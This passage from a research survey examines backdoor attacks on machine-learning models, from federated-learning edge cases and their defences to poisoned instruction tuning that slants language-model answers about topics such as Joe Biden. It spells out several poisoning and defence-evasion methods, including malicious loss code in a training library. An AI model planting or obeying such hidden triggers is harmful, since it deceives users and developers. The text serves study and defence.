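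Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used sentences to test more directly how rarity helps an attacker. They varied one word at a time in the pasta sentence and measured the overall size of the update the attacker had to submit.

| Last word of the trigger | Attacker's word | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| looks | delicious | 45.7 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
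| is | palatable | 89.5 |

Replacing "is", which appeared 8.6 million times in the collection of Reddit posts, with "tastes", which appeared only 11,000 times, halved the necessary update. Many different words follow "is" in the posts, so the attacker has more to override. When choosing a word for the model to suggest, however, the attacker benefits from a common one, because the model is already more likely to suggest it. "Amazing", with 1.1 million appearances, took a much smaller change than "palatable", with about 1,000.

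Backdoors with rare triggers also last longer. Honest participants seldom type the trigger sentence, so their training rarely changes the parameters involved. This fits the explanation for the striped walls. The evidence is somewhat better here because the experimenters could choose the words and count how often each one occurs.

However, the trigger sentence is as fixed as a patch, so these results don't show whether a model can learn a feature that varies, like green paint on a car. The evidence for that comes from the image experiments.

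### Three held-out pictures

To measure success on the car features, Bagdasaryan and colleagues kept three pictures out of the attacker's training data. They made 1,000 randomly rotated and cropped versions of them and counted how many the joint model classified as birds. A success rate of nearly 100% on this test is less precise than it sounds, because it was based on at most three different cars for any one feature.

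A tilted copy of a photograph still shows the same car in the same paint and light. If the model classifies one version as a bird, it will probably do so for most of the others. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size, which is the number of unrelated pictures that would carry the same information. For 1,000 versions of three pictures, or about 333 of each, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + 332\rho}$$

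where $\rho$ is the correlation between the results for two versions of the same picture. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the 1,000 versions are worth about six unrelated cars. If $\rho$ is 1, they are worth three.

Three successes out of three give only a rough estimate of the backdoor's success rate. A backdoor that worked on 37% of green cars would still succeed on three randomly chosen ones about one time in 20, since $0.37^3 \approx 0.05$. An experimenter would need to test 29 green cars without a failure to rule out a true success rate below 90% with the same confidence. CIFAR-10 yielded only 30, and the attacker needed most of those for training.

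The test was better suited to Bagdasaryan and colleagues' main question, whether a backdoor survives averaging. They used the same pictures to score model replacement and data poisoning, so the large gap between the two methods is probably real. The success on held-out pictures is also some evidence that the model had done more than memorize the attacker's photographs. It is weak evidence, however, that the model would classify a new green car as a bird nearly every time, because the new car might be a darker green or half hidden behind a tree.

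The division of the data also favoured the attacker. Outside an experiment, some honest participants would have correctly labelled pictures of green cars. These pictures would do little to prevent the backdoor from appearing, because replacement overrides everyone else's contribution in the round when it happens, but they would help to remove it afterwards, when honest training starts to correct the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge that the joint model forgets a backdoor faster if honest participants' data contains similar features, so their results for green cars probably overstate how long the backdoor would last in practice.

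In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues dropped this assumption by giving honest participants correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. They found that the attack's success depended heavily on the share of participants the attacker controlled. Limiting the size of each update and adding a little noise weakened the attack without harming the model's overall performance.

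Narrow testing has remained a problem. *BackFed* (2025) evaluated later federated attacks and defences with the same tests on three datasets, and many performed worse than their inventors had reported. Malicious participants often needed so much extra training time that a server could exclude them by setting a deadline.

The 2018 experiments also did little to measure unintended activations. The steady accuracy on ordinary pictures does rule out widespread errors on common green objects. If the model had started classifying half of the 1,000 frogs in CIFAR-10's test set as birds because they were green, its accuracy on the set's 10,000 pictures would have dropped by about five percentage points. Green lorries are too rare for errors on them to show up in this figure. Later researchers reused the car pictures, including in models trained in one place without averaging, where an attacker needs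 only wrong labels.

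## Southwest aeroplanes labelled as trucks: rare inputs and the limits of defence

In 2019, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues weakened federated backdoors with size limits and noise, but the honest participants had correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded in *Attack of the Tails* (2020) with backdoors for inputs so rare that honest participants would hardly ever have them. In their main example, an image classifier labels Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks.

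### How rare an edge case is

An edge-case input is valid for the task but very rare in the training and test data. Wang and colleagues define a set of such examples, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}$, by a limit on probability:

$$P_X(x) \le p \quad \text{for every } (x, y) \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}$$

Here $P_X(x)$ is the probability of encountering the input $x$, and $p$ is a small positive number. The attacker can choose any label $y$. The definition excludes $p = 0$ because inputs that never occur naturally are easier to recognise as foreign.

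Almost every photograph meets this definition if it is taken literally, since the same arrangement of pixels hardly ever occurs twice. The attacker therefore needs a way to compare how unusual different inputs are. Wang and colleagues passed ordinary digits through a trained network, recorded the values in its second-to-last layer and fitted a statistical model to them. Digits from old Swedish church records had a much lower probability density under this model than ordinary test digits.

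The rarity of their triggers protects these backdoors from honest correction, as with the striped walls, and from ordinary tests. Suppose one picture in 100,000 shows a Southwest aeroplane. A test set of 10,000 pictures then has only about a 10% chance of containing one, and a single error wouldn't alarm anyone. A service that classifies a million pictures a day would still receive about ten of them daily.

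### Five tasks

Wang and colleagues collected the rare inputs by hand for five tasks.

| Ordinary data | Rare inputs | Attacker's label | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | Southwest Airlines aeroplanes | Truck | 200 |
| EMNIST handwritten digits | Sevens from Swedish church records | 1 | 3,383 |
| ImageNet pictures | People in traditional Cretan costume | A class picked at random | 1,000 |
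| Sentiment140 tweets | Positive tweets naming the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative | 1,948 |
| Reddit posts | Sentences about Athens | An unflattering next word | 80,000 |

Wang and colleagues report that they could plant these backdoors if 0.5% to 1% of participants were malicious. An attacker who took part less often needed more rounds but eventually succeeded. Shrinking the network made the backdoor harder to plant, but it also made the model worse at its ordinary task.

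The aeroplane test was stronger than the 2018 test with three held-out cars. Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photographs of Southwest aeroplanes, kept 49 for testing, and added rotated copies to bring the test set to 196. The Athens test was weaker because it used the same sentences for training and testing, so it shows only that the model remembered the attacker's sentences, not that it had learned a general response to the city.

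Even the aeroplane test doesn't show which feature the model learned, because the success rates cover only Southwest aeroplanes. The attacker's pictures came from an image search, and Wang and colleagues shrank them to match CIFAR-10. The model might have learned the airline's colours, or a broader feature of brightly painted aeroplanes or shrunken web photographs. If it learned a broader feature, other airlines' aeroplanes would set off the backdoor unintentionally.

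### When honest participants have the same pictures

To test how much the attack depends on rarity, Wang and colleagues gave honest participants none, half or 90% of the rare examples, with correct labels. In all five tasks, the attack became less effective as the honest share grew, though they describe it as still "relatively strong" when honest participants held half. They think honest training erases the backdoor, much as correctly labelled counterexamples weaken an attack in ordinary training.

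However, an even split of the examples doesn't give the two sides equal influence. In one version of the Athens test, the experimenters distributed 40,000 copies of a sentence with a positive ending among 80,000 participants. Only ten participants trained in each round, so training used about five of these copies per round on average, or 50 over ten rounds. The attacker took part in one of those ten rounds, with 100 copies of the negative sentence. Honest examples help only when the participants who hold them are training, and a large project selects any one participant very rarely.

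### What the proofs establish

Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that backdoors are hard to prevent and detect. Their first theorem connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool an untampered model. According to the theorem, if such alterations exist for a set of rare inputs, a small change to the model's weights would produce the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs.

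The proof changes a single layer of the network. Let $W$ be the layer's weights and $h_j$ the values that reach the layer when the network processes example $j$. An adversarial alteration of a rare input changes $h_j$ by some amount $e_j$. The attacker wants a weight change $\Delta$ that satisfies

$$\Delta h_j = 0 \ \text{ for ordinary examples}, \qquad \Delta h_j = W e_j \ \text{ for rare examples}$$

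With these weights, the layer's output for an ordinary example stays the same. For a rare example it becomes $W(h_j + e_j)$, which is what the original layer would have produced for the altered input. The later layers then do the rest and give the attacker's label. The smallest suitable change satisfies

$$\|\Delta\| \le \frac{\varepsilon \sqrt{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}|}}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a limit on the size of the adversarial alterations and $|\mathcal{D}_{\text{edge}}|$ is the number of rare examples. The number $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix whose rows are the $h_j$. It is close to zero when the layer can barely tell some combination of examples apart.

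The theorem assumes a fully connected network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. It also assumes that no layer can enlarge a difference between two inputs. The most restrictive assumption is that the vectors $h_j$ are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires the layer to have at least as many inputs as there are examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, but the last layer of the network Wang and colleagues trained on it has 512 inputs. The proof therefore doesn't cover that layer, although a backdoor may still exist there.

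The theorem also covers only a fixed list of examples. It doesn't show that the changed network would misclassify a new photograph of a Southwest aeroplane, or that an attacker could produce the new weights through training. Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, but this follows only under the theorem's assumptions, and only if a defence has to rule out every possible change to the weights.

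A lower bound in the same theorem gives a reason to choose unusual inputs. If a rare input and an ordinary one produce nearly the same values in a layer, separating them requires a large weight change. Some rare inputs, such as the green cars, still produce values similar to those of ordinary inputs.

#### Checking every input

The second result concerns a defender who has the finished network $f$ and a reference function $g$ that gives the correct answer for every input. Wang and colleagues prove that deciding whether $f$ and $g$ agree everywhere is NP-hard. Their proof uses 3-SAT, a known hard problem in which one must decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With 100 variables there are about $10^{30}$ choices. Wang and colleagues construct a network that differs from its reference function on some input exactly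 when a satisfying choice exists, so a fast general method for comparing the two would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

This is a worst-case statement, meaning that no known method is fast on every possible network, including networks built to encode logical puzzles. A detector only has to work on networks produced by training, and it can be useful even if it misses some backdoors. Similarly, programs that solve 3-SAT routinely handle large engineering problems because those problems are seldom the hardest possible ones.

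Exact agreement with the correct answers is also the wrong test for a backdoor, because every real classifier makes some mistakes and clean models would fail too. The defender wants to know whether the mistakes follow a pattern that an attacker would choose, which the proof doesn't address.

#### Hiding in a tiny region

The third result is that two functions can differ only in a region of exponentially small measure, which means that its volume shrinks exponentially as the number of inputs grows. A simple case shows how. Let $f$ be zero everywhere, and let

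$$g(x) = \max\left(0,\ x_1 + \dots + x_n - n + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

for inputs $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The function $g$ is positive only when nearly all the inputs are close to 1. That region has volume $(1/2)^n / n!$, which for ten inputs is already less than three parts in ten billion. Everywhere else $g$ is flat, so a search that follows its slope has nothing to guide it. (The region in Wang and colleagues' own proof sketch covers half of the space, but a smaller one like this gives the result they state.)

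The result assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all possible values, but photographs are not. Nearly every random arrangement of pixels looks like static, so photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and a defender can begin the search with them instead of random points. A semantic backdoor also has to respond to inputs that people encounter, or it would be useless to the attacker. The proof therefore doesn't account for the chance that a defender with a large and varied collection of photographs will find the backdoor.

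### Filters that reject honest participants

Wang and colleagues tested five defences, including the size limit and added noise from the 2019 study. A third, RFA, replaces the average of the updates with a geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values. The other two, Krum and Multi-Krum, measure how far each update lies from its nearest neighbours. Krum keeps only the most central update in each round, while Multi-Krum keeps several. These filters need to see individual updates, so a server that uses secure aggregation can't apply them in their usual form.

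An attacker who could change only their own training data got past the size limit and RFA in the aeroplane task. Krum and Multi-Krum stopped this attacker, although Multi-Krum failed in the tweet task. An attacker who also controlled the training process could keep each update close enough to the honest ones to pass every defence. Krum could help this attacker, because when it selected the malicious update, it discarded all the others.

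The same filters also excluded honest participants. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest participants and recorded whose updates the server accepted. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. Multi-Krum occasionally did, but only when several of the honest participants with Southwest pictures were in the same round. A distance filter detects unusual updates but cannot distinguish those caused by wrong labels from those caused by uncommon aeroplanes. Adding noise had a similar drawback, since it reduced the model's accuracy more on Southwest aeroplanes than on ordinary pictures.

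A further experiment measured what this exclusion does to the finished model. Wang and colleagues spread CIFAR-10 evenly over 90 participants, all of whom trained in every round. One honest participant also had 588 pictures of aeroplanes from another carrier, WOW Airlines, correctly labelled as aeroplanes. The attacker labelled Southwest aeroplanes as trucks for 50 rounds. To measure fairness, the experimenters compared the model's accuracy on the data of the worst-served and best-served participants:

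$$\text{AP ratio} = \frac{p_{\min}}{p_{\max}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model works equally well for everyone. If it were right 80% of the time for one participant and 40% for another, the ratio would be 0.5.

Krum stopped the backdoor, but the server also rejected the participant with the WOW pictures, so the model recognised those aeroplanes poorly and the ratio was low. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

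Krum is an extreme case of this conflict. With 90 participants, it discards 89 updates in every round, so ordinary participants' updates are usually rejected too. They lose little, because the accepted update comes from data like their own. No other participant had data like the WOW participant's. A filter that kept more updates might treat this participant better, and the Multi-Krum results suggest that unusual participants fare better when there are several of them.

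### Defences after 2020

Later researchers have mostly tested their defences on artificial patterns. *Color Matters* (2026), a study of how a trigger's colour affects federated attacks, observes that most evaluations use a narrow range of fixed triggers. It is therefore unclear whether the defences would work if the same object appeared in a different form.

*BackFed*, the 2025 benchmark, includes both a patch and Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack, so the two can be compared directly. The table gives average success rates over the last 30 rounds of an attack in which 10% of participants were malicious. FEMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters, divided among participants by writer.

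| Defence | CIFAR-10, patch | CIFAR-10, edge case | FEMNIST, patch | FEMNIST, edge case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 46.6% | 65.2% | 91.6% |
| Size limit | 48.9% | 46.8% | 66.9% | 93.8% |
| Median | 59.5% | 50.7% | 26.4% | 88.5% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 96.5% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

On handwriting, Krum nearly eliminated the patch backdoor but did nothing against the edge cases, so a test using only patches would make it look effective. The robust learning rate, which reverses changes that too few participants agree on, did much better on handwriting. Its low figure for edge cases on CIFAR-10 is misleading, because the backdoor's success rate reached 100% at another point in the same experiment and stayed above 50% for 133 rounds after the attack ended.

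*BackFed* also reports how often filters reject honest updates. Against edge cases on CIFAR-10, the Indicator detector caught 99.2% of the malicious updates, but about six out of every seven updates it rejected were honest. FLAME, which groups updates by direction before limiting their size and adding noise, caught only 7.0% of the malicious updates, and 97% of those it rejected were honest. Multi-Krum had the best balance, with 83.5% of its rejections correct, but only because the experimenters told it how many malicious updates to expect. The edge-case attack's success rate under Multi-Krum was still 35.4%, although the accompanying text gives it as below 20%.

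Indicator removed nearly every malicious update, yet 24.4% of the edge-case inputs still received the attacker's label. The attack may not have caused all of these errors, because a clean model might also mistake some unfamiliar aeroplanes for trucks. The attack's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for a clean model.

#### Three degrees of rarity

*Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025) compared three kinds of backdoor, all triggered by unedited inputs. In the first, the attacker labelled dogs as trucks, which honest participants could correct because they had pictures of dogs. In the second, an edge case, the attacker labelled Southwest aeroplanes as trucks. In the third, Neves removed all dogs from the honest data, and the attacker labelled dogs as cats. The attacker made small changes over many rounds and kept them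 similar to honest updates.

Neves tried these backdoors against ten defences on CIFAR-10, with three malicious participants among the ten in each round. All three kinds worked at first. The difference appeared 600 rounds after the attack stopped:

| Backdoor | Highest success rate | Success 600 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs (dogs as trucks) | 71.6–97.0% | 0–59.8% |
| Edge cases (Southwest aeroplanes as trucks) | 98.0–100% | 73.4–98.0% |
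| Inputs missing from honest data (dogs as cats) | 90.8–97.9% | 77.2–89.4% |

The ranges, which cover the ten defences, are good evidence that rarity protects a backdoor from correction, at least when the attacker controls 30% of each round. The figures for dogs labelled as cats overstate the attack's effect, because a model trained without dogs would probably classify many of them as cats anyway. Neves found that the success rate was already above 60% when the attack began in several tests of this kind. When the attacker labelled camels as clouds, a less natural mistake, success without any defence fell from 98.0% to 37.8% over the same 600 rounds.

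Edge-case backdoors don't always last, either. In a test without defences, the success rate of the backdoor for Swedish sevens fell from 100% to 16.4% after 600 rounds when the model had to recognise letters as well as digits. A backdoor for sentences about Athens disappeared within 300 rounds. As with the green cars, honest training on similar inputs may have overwritten the attacker's label.

#### Natural-looking and uncertain triggers

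In 2026, Herath and colleagues tested FLAME, Multi-Krum and three other ways of combining updates on natural-looking triggers. They added sunglasses to faces and a small blue hat above stop signs. Under Multi-Krum, an attack designed to resemble honest training succeeded on 84.5% of the sunglasses pictures, compared with 52.1% for a simpler attack. Under FLAME, both attacks succeeded about 60% of the time with the same type of network.

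Herath and colleagues conclude that robustness claims based only on patches can be too optimistic. That agrees with the results for Krum in *BackFed*, but their main comparison is between two attacks that use the same edited pictures, so it is better evidence about the attacker's method than about the difference between sunglasses and a patch. The share of malicious participants, two of eight, is also much larger than an attacker could expect in a project with thousands of phones.

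In *TASER*, Huang and Yang (2026) propose a defence for groups of drones that train a model without a central server. Each drone converts its update into frequencies, as audio compression does with sound, and shares only the components that matter most for the ordinary task. They reason that attackers who imitate honest updates end up concentrating their changes in a narrow band of frequencies. The defence kept attack success below 20% and reduced accuracy by about five percentage points on CIFAR-10.

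One of the two attacks in that study was Wang and colleagues' edge-case attack, but the poisoned data reportedly also contained a fixed trigger pattern, so it is uncertain how natural the triggers were. The reported accuracy covers only the ordinary task, so it doesn't show whether the defence also discards what an honest drone has learned from unusual pictures.

Outside federated learning, *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) includes sunglasses, masks and tattoos in its tests alongside artificial triggers.

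#### Combining two kinds of defence

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a general account of why federated defences fail. They classify attacks by how far the average malicious update lies from the average honest one:

$$\delta = \left\| \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{u}_{\text{honest}}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\bar{u}_{\text{malicious}}\right] \right\|_2$$

A filter such as Krum works when this distance is large, because the malicious update stands out. Removal, in which the server trains the combined model a little more on clean data, works when the distance is small, because the extra training erases only weak backdoors. Suppose the filter stops everything above a distance $\delta_1$ and removal succeeds for every distance below $\delta_2$. If $\delta_1$ is 5 and $\delta_2$ is 3, an attacker can defeat the combination by aiming for a distance of 4. There is no such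 gap if $\delta_2$ is at least as large as $\delta_1$.

Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pair of defences closes the gap, and they tested this against an attacker who knows the defence and sees every honest update in advance. Seven defences, used singly or combined without regard to the gap, failed on CIFAR-10 with one to four malicious participants out of 20. Three of the new combinations withstood eight malicious participants. The attack success rate was 13.7% against extra training combined with FLAME, 26.9% with Krum and 35.5% with the Multi-Metrics filter. These three models had accuracies between 74.9% and 79.6%, compared with 84.6% for an undefended model facing the same number of attackers. Three other combinations failed, so combining a filter with a removal method isn't enough in itself.

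These are strong results against a demanding attacker, but they come from artificial triggers. Fenaux and colleagues mention green cars when they define semantic backdoors but report no test on a natural feature. The results from Neves are a reason for caution, because 600 rounds of honest training after an attack left most of the Southwest backdoor in place, and such training resembles the server's extra training on clean data. The server's version might remove more of the backdoor, since it uses much larger steps at first.

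The extra training also requires the server to have clean data of its own. *BackFed* considers this unrealistic, because federated learning exists to keep data away from the server. Fenaux and colleagues reply that 2,000 pictures, less than one participant's share, were enough and could come from public sources or volunteers. A set of that size would contain few edge cases. Correctly labelled pictures of Southwest aeroplanes would help remove that particular backdoor, but the server would first have to guess which airline the attacker had chosen.

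## Names and topics as triggers in text models

In the federated experiments, attackers used the opening of a sentence and the name of the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as triggers in text models. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used the name of Ed Wood, whom they chose for his reputation as the worst director of all time. Their backdoored model, which classifies film reviews as positive or negative, gives a positive label to nearly every review that mentions him, however harsh.

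### Film reviews that mention Ed Wood

The attacker in this case inserts malicious code into the loss computation of a software library that developers use for training, rather than tampering with the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack "blind" because the attacker sees neither the data nor the finished model.

For each batch of reviews, the code first computes the ordinary loss, $\ell_m$. It then copies the reviews, replaces a random part of each copy with the name "Ed Wood", labels all the copies positive and computes a second loss, $\ell_{m^*}$. The library trains the model on a weighted sum of the two:

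$$\ell = \alpha_0 \ell_m + \alpha_1 \ell_{m^*}$$

The attacker can't try out different weights, so the code sets them during training. It looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha_0,\, \alpha_1 \ge 0,\ \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 = 1} \left\| \alpha_0 \nabla \ell_m + \alpha_1 \nabla \ell_{m^*} \right\|^2$$

The gradient of a loss is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Here there are two losses, one for ordinary reviews and one for the backdoor. A small step against the shortest weighted average of their gradients lowers both losses, if any small step can. The model therefore learns the backdoor without getting noticeably worse at ordinary reviews.

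Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general text, and trained it further on 10,000 reviews from the website IMDb. Accuracy on 5,000 test reviews barely changed, from 91.4% to 91.3%, but the backdoor raised the share of reviews with the trigger name that were labeled positive from 53% to 98%. The share started at 53% because about half of these reviews were probably positive anyway. Among those that a clean model would label negative, the backdoor changed the label of about 96%.

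Few of the test reviews mention Ed Wood, so the 98% was probably measured mostly on reviews with the name inserted. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov show two genuine reviews that the backdoored model got wrong. One complains that even Ed Wood could have made a better film, and the other calls a different director "the poor man's Ed Wood". Neither film was by Wood, so a passing mention was enough to trigger the backdoor.

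This attack meets the strict definition of a semantic backdoor when the model is in use, because reviewers write the name themselves, but not during training, because the code edits the reviews. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's looser definition requires only that the trigger already occurs in some unmodified inputs.

As with edited photographs, the editing probably makes the backdoor more precise, because the model trains on the same reviews with and without the name. Genuine reviews that mention Ed Wood may often discuss cheap horror films, and a model trained only on relabelled ones might learn that topic as the trigger instead of the name. A name is a nearly fixed string, so the experiment doesn't show whether a text model can learn a trigger that people express in many ways.

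### Questions about a topic

A trigger can be a topic, such as Joe Biden, that covers questions about his health policy, his career or his foreign policy. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors that respond to topics. They targeted instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a language model on example requests and answers to make it a useful assistant.

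The attacker chooses a set of requests $X_t$, such as all those about Biden, and a "virtual prompt" $p$, such as "Describe Joe Biden negatively." The backdoored model $M$ should then behave as if the user had added $p$ to any request on the topic:

$$M(x) = \begin{cases} \text{response to } x \oplus p & \text{if } x \in X_t \\ \text{response to } x & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two pieces of text. To make the poisoned data, Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write varied requests about the topic. They added the virtual prompt to each one and collected answers from another OpenAI model, the teacher. Then they deleted the virtual prompt, so that each ordinary request had a slanted answer and no visible reason for it.

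This is closer to the strict definition than the Ed Wood attack is. Nobody inserts a trigger into an existing request, in training or in use, and only the answers are wrong. But the attacker adds new examples, and the output is slanted free text instead of a single label.

Yan and colleagues put 520 such examples into the 52,002 used to train Alpaca, a small open assistant. They then asked 200 new questions per topic and had ChatGPT rate the answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it rated negative.

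| Topic | Clean model | Clean model, openly told to be negative | Backdoored model | Teacher, openly told to be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |

The backdoor worked better than openly asking the clean model for a negative answer, and about as well as asking the teacher for one. A rate of 44.5% is therefore close to the most this method could achieve. Some questions, such as which president Biden served under, leave little room for criticism. Even with only 52 poisoned examples, 40% of answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 examples, 26% were. Larger models were no safer, and with a lighter training method the rate rose from 33.0% in a model with 7 billion parameters to 40.5% in one with 65 billion.

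Yan and colleagues also measured unintended activations. After the attack on Biden, negative answers about Kamala Harris rose from 0% to 1.5%, and those about Donald Trump from 35.5% to 36.0%. The effect spread most from OpenAI to its competitor DeepMind, where the rate rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. In another test, the backdoor was meant to add a harmless line of code to answers about the programming language Python. The line appeared in 39.6% of those answers but only 3.0% of answers about Java.

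These backdoors spread much less than the ear rule in the cat and dog example would. The clean training data may explain this, because its ordinary answers about many other subjects would serve as counterexamples. Without the clean model for comparison, the 36% for Trump would look like a serious unintended activation.

#### Two kinds of clean example

Clean answers about the trigger topic itself weaken the backdoor. Yan and colleagues kept about 260 poisoned examples about Biden in the training data and added clean answers to other questions about him. The last column shows how strong the effect would be if it were proportional to the share of poisoned examples.

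| Clean examples about Biden | Poisoned share of the added Biden examples | Negative answers | Proportional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| 130 | 67% | 29.0% | 29.7% |
| 260 | 50% | 21.5% | 22.3% |
| 390 | 40% | 14.5% | 17.8% |
| 520 | 33% | 13.0% | 14.8% |

The measured rates are close to the proportional ones. In the example with dogs, the attack fails once fewer than half of the pointy-eared dogs have the wrong label, but the language model's slant faded gradually, and some of it remained even when clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones two to one. A developer could protect popular programming languages with clean examples, but Yan and colleagues point out that no one can cover every controversial topic.

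Clean examples without the trigger can have the opposite effect, as with the number sequences for a user called Michael. *Homeopathic Learning* also reports a version with bird names. In 600 poisoned examples, Michael asked for the name of a bird and received an obsolete one from an 1838 book. A model trained on these alone answered Michael's general questions in a 19th-century style 8.1% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples in which James or Alice received a modern bird name raised the rate for Michael to 71.9%, while other user names rarely triggered the style. The clean examples tied the old bird names to Michael rather than to birds in general.

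### Topics compared with fixed words

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a topic works better as a trigger than a fixed word, which Yan and colleagues didn't test. It uses the same three topics as their study and a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The attacker is assumed to build the model and to be able to poison any share of the data, so the experiments cover poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

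Two of the attacks, CBA and EmbedX, used fixed words such as "truck" and "honestly". CBA needs several words in different parts of the request, while EmbedX changes how the model represents the trigger words internally. The topic alone triggered the other three attacks: virtual prompt injection, ordinary fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In half of the tests, the slanted training answer followed an ordinary answer to the same request.

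Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative the answers were on a scale equivalent to 0 to 1. Llama 2 scored 0.13 before any attack. The table shows the average scores for attacks meant to produce negative answers.

| Attack | Trigger | Slanted answer alone | Slanted answer after an ordinary one |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | Several fixed words | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| EmbedX | Fixed words | 0.22 | 0.21 |
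| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Topic | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DPO | Topic | 0.29 | 0.26 |

Das and colleagues conclude that topic triggers are generally more effective at producing negative answers. However, the training answers for virtual prompt injection came from GPT-4, a much stronger model, while those for the other attacks came from Llama 2 itself. Das and colleagues think this is why virtual prompt injection did best, so its lead isn't good evidence that topic triggers themselves are more effective.

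The other two topic attacks give weaker support than their averages suggest. With the slanted answer alone, ordinary fine-tuning scored an average of 0.14 when up to half of the data was poisoned, barely above the clean model's score. It scored 0.42 when all the data was poisoned, but that data had no clean examples to teach the model to confine its negativity to one topic. The study's measures don't include ratings of answers on other topics, so this model may have become negative about everything.

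DPO achieved the highest single score, 0.61 for answers about Biden. But the same model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 0.25, fell from 0.46 to 0.21, so a user would soon notice that something was wrong with the model.

None of the attacks made the answers much more positive. The attacked models' average scores were between 0.11 and 0.15, compared with 0.13 for the clean model. Llama 2's answers about these topics were already positive, which left little room to make them more so. Yan and colleagues had the same problem earlier with Alpaca, because 82.5% of its answers about Biden were positive before the attack.

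### Learning a meaning or a string

A model may respond to more than the exact words of a trigger phrase. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested this with models that give harmful answers. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, tends to behave badly on unrelated questions too. Saxena examined whether a trigger could confine this behaviour.

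Saxena trained three open models on bad medical advice. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models then answered general questions, such as what to do when bored. Depending on the model, 12.2% to 22.8% of the answers were misaligned when the question included the instruction, compared with at most 1.0% when it didn't.

The fine-tuning data contained no harmless examples, so a model doesn't always need the contrast that strengthened the backdoors for Michael. The separation was weaker for other subjects. After training on risky financial advice, the same three models gave misaligned answers 6.25% to 16.25% of the time even without the instruction. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are too common in general knowledge for a model to isolate them.

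Saxena then changed the wording. Two paraphrases of the instruction about tags reduced the rate in one model from 21.8% to 11.2% and 10.0%. In a separate test, the training instruction told the model to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". The results for that phrase and three variants were:

| Phrase in the instruction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| It looks like a duck (used in training) | 17.5% |
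| It quacks like a duck | 23.8% |
| It walks like a duck | 17.5% |
| It's probably a duck | 15.0% |

If the model had memorised the exact string, the last three phrases would have had no effect. It must have learned something common to all four, which Saxena takes to be the concept of an instruction about ducks.

There are simpler explanations. The model may be responding to the word "duck", which all four phrases contain, or it may have learned to respond to any request to begin with a set phrase. Testing "it swims like a mallard" would show whether the meaning triggers the backdoor without the word, and "it looks like a truck" would show whether the form triggers it without the meaning. Saxena compared the phrases only with questions that had no added phrase. The paraphrases about tags have the same problem, because they all name the tags.

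The higher rate for quacking may be due to chance. Saxena describes a sample of 400 answers per condition, but the duck results are all multiples of 1.25 percentage points, as they would be with 80 answers. In that case, 23.8% and 17.5% represent 19 and 14 misaligned answers, a difference that could easily be random. There is much stronger evidence that the variants work at all than that one works better than the original.

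The duck phrase also isn't a natural feature of the question. Someone who is bored and wants a suggestion wouldn't ask for an answer that starts with a remark about ducks, so an attacker would have to add that instruction. This backdoor is better described as a patch backdoor whose trigger can be worded in different ways than as a semantic backdoor in the strict sense.

#### Instructions with the opposite meaning

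In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied inoculation prompting, in which a developer adds an instruction during training that asks for a bad behaviour, with the aim that the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and not show it otherwise. They found that a prompt with the opposite meaning to the instruction can also work as a trigger.

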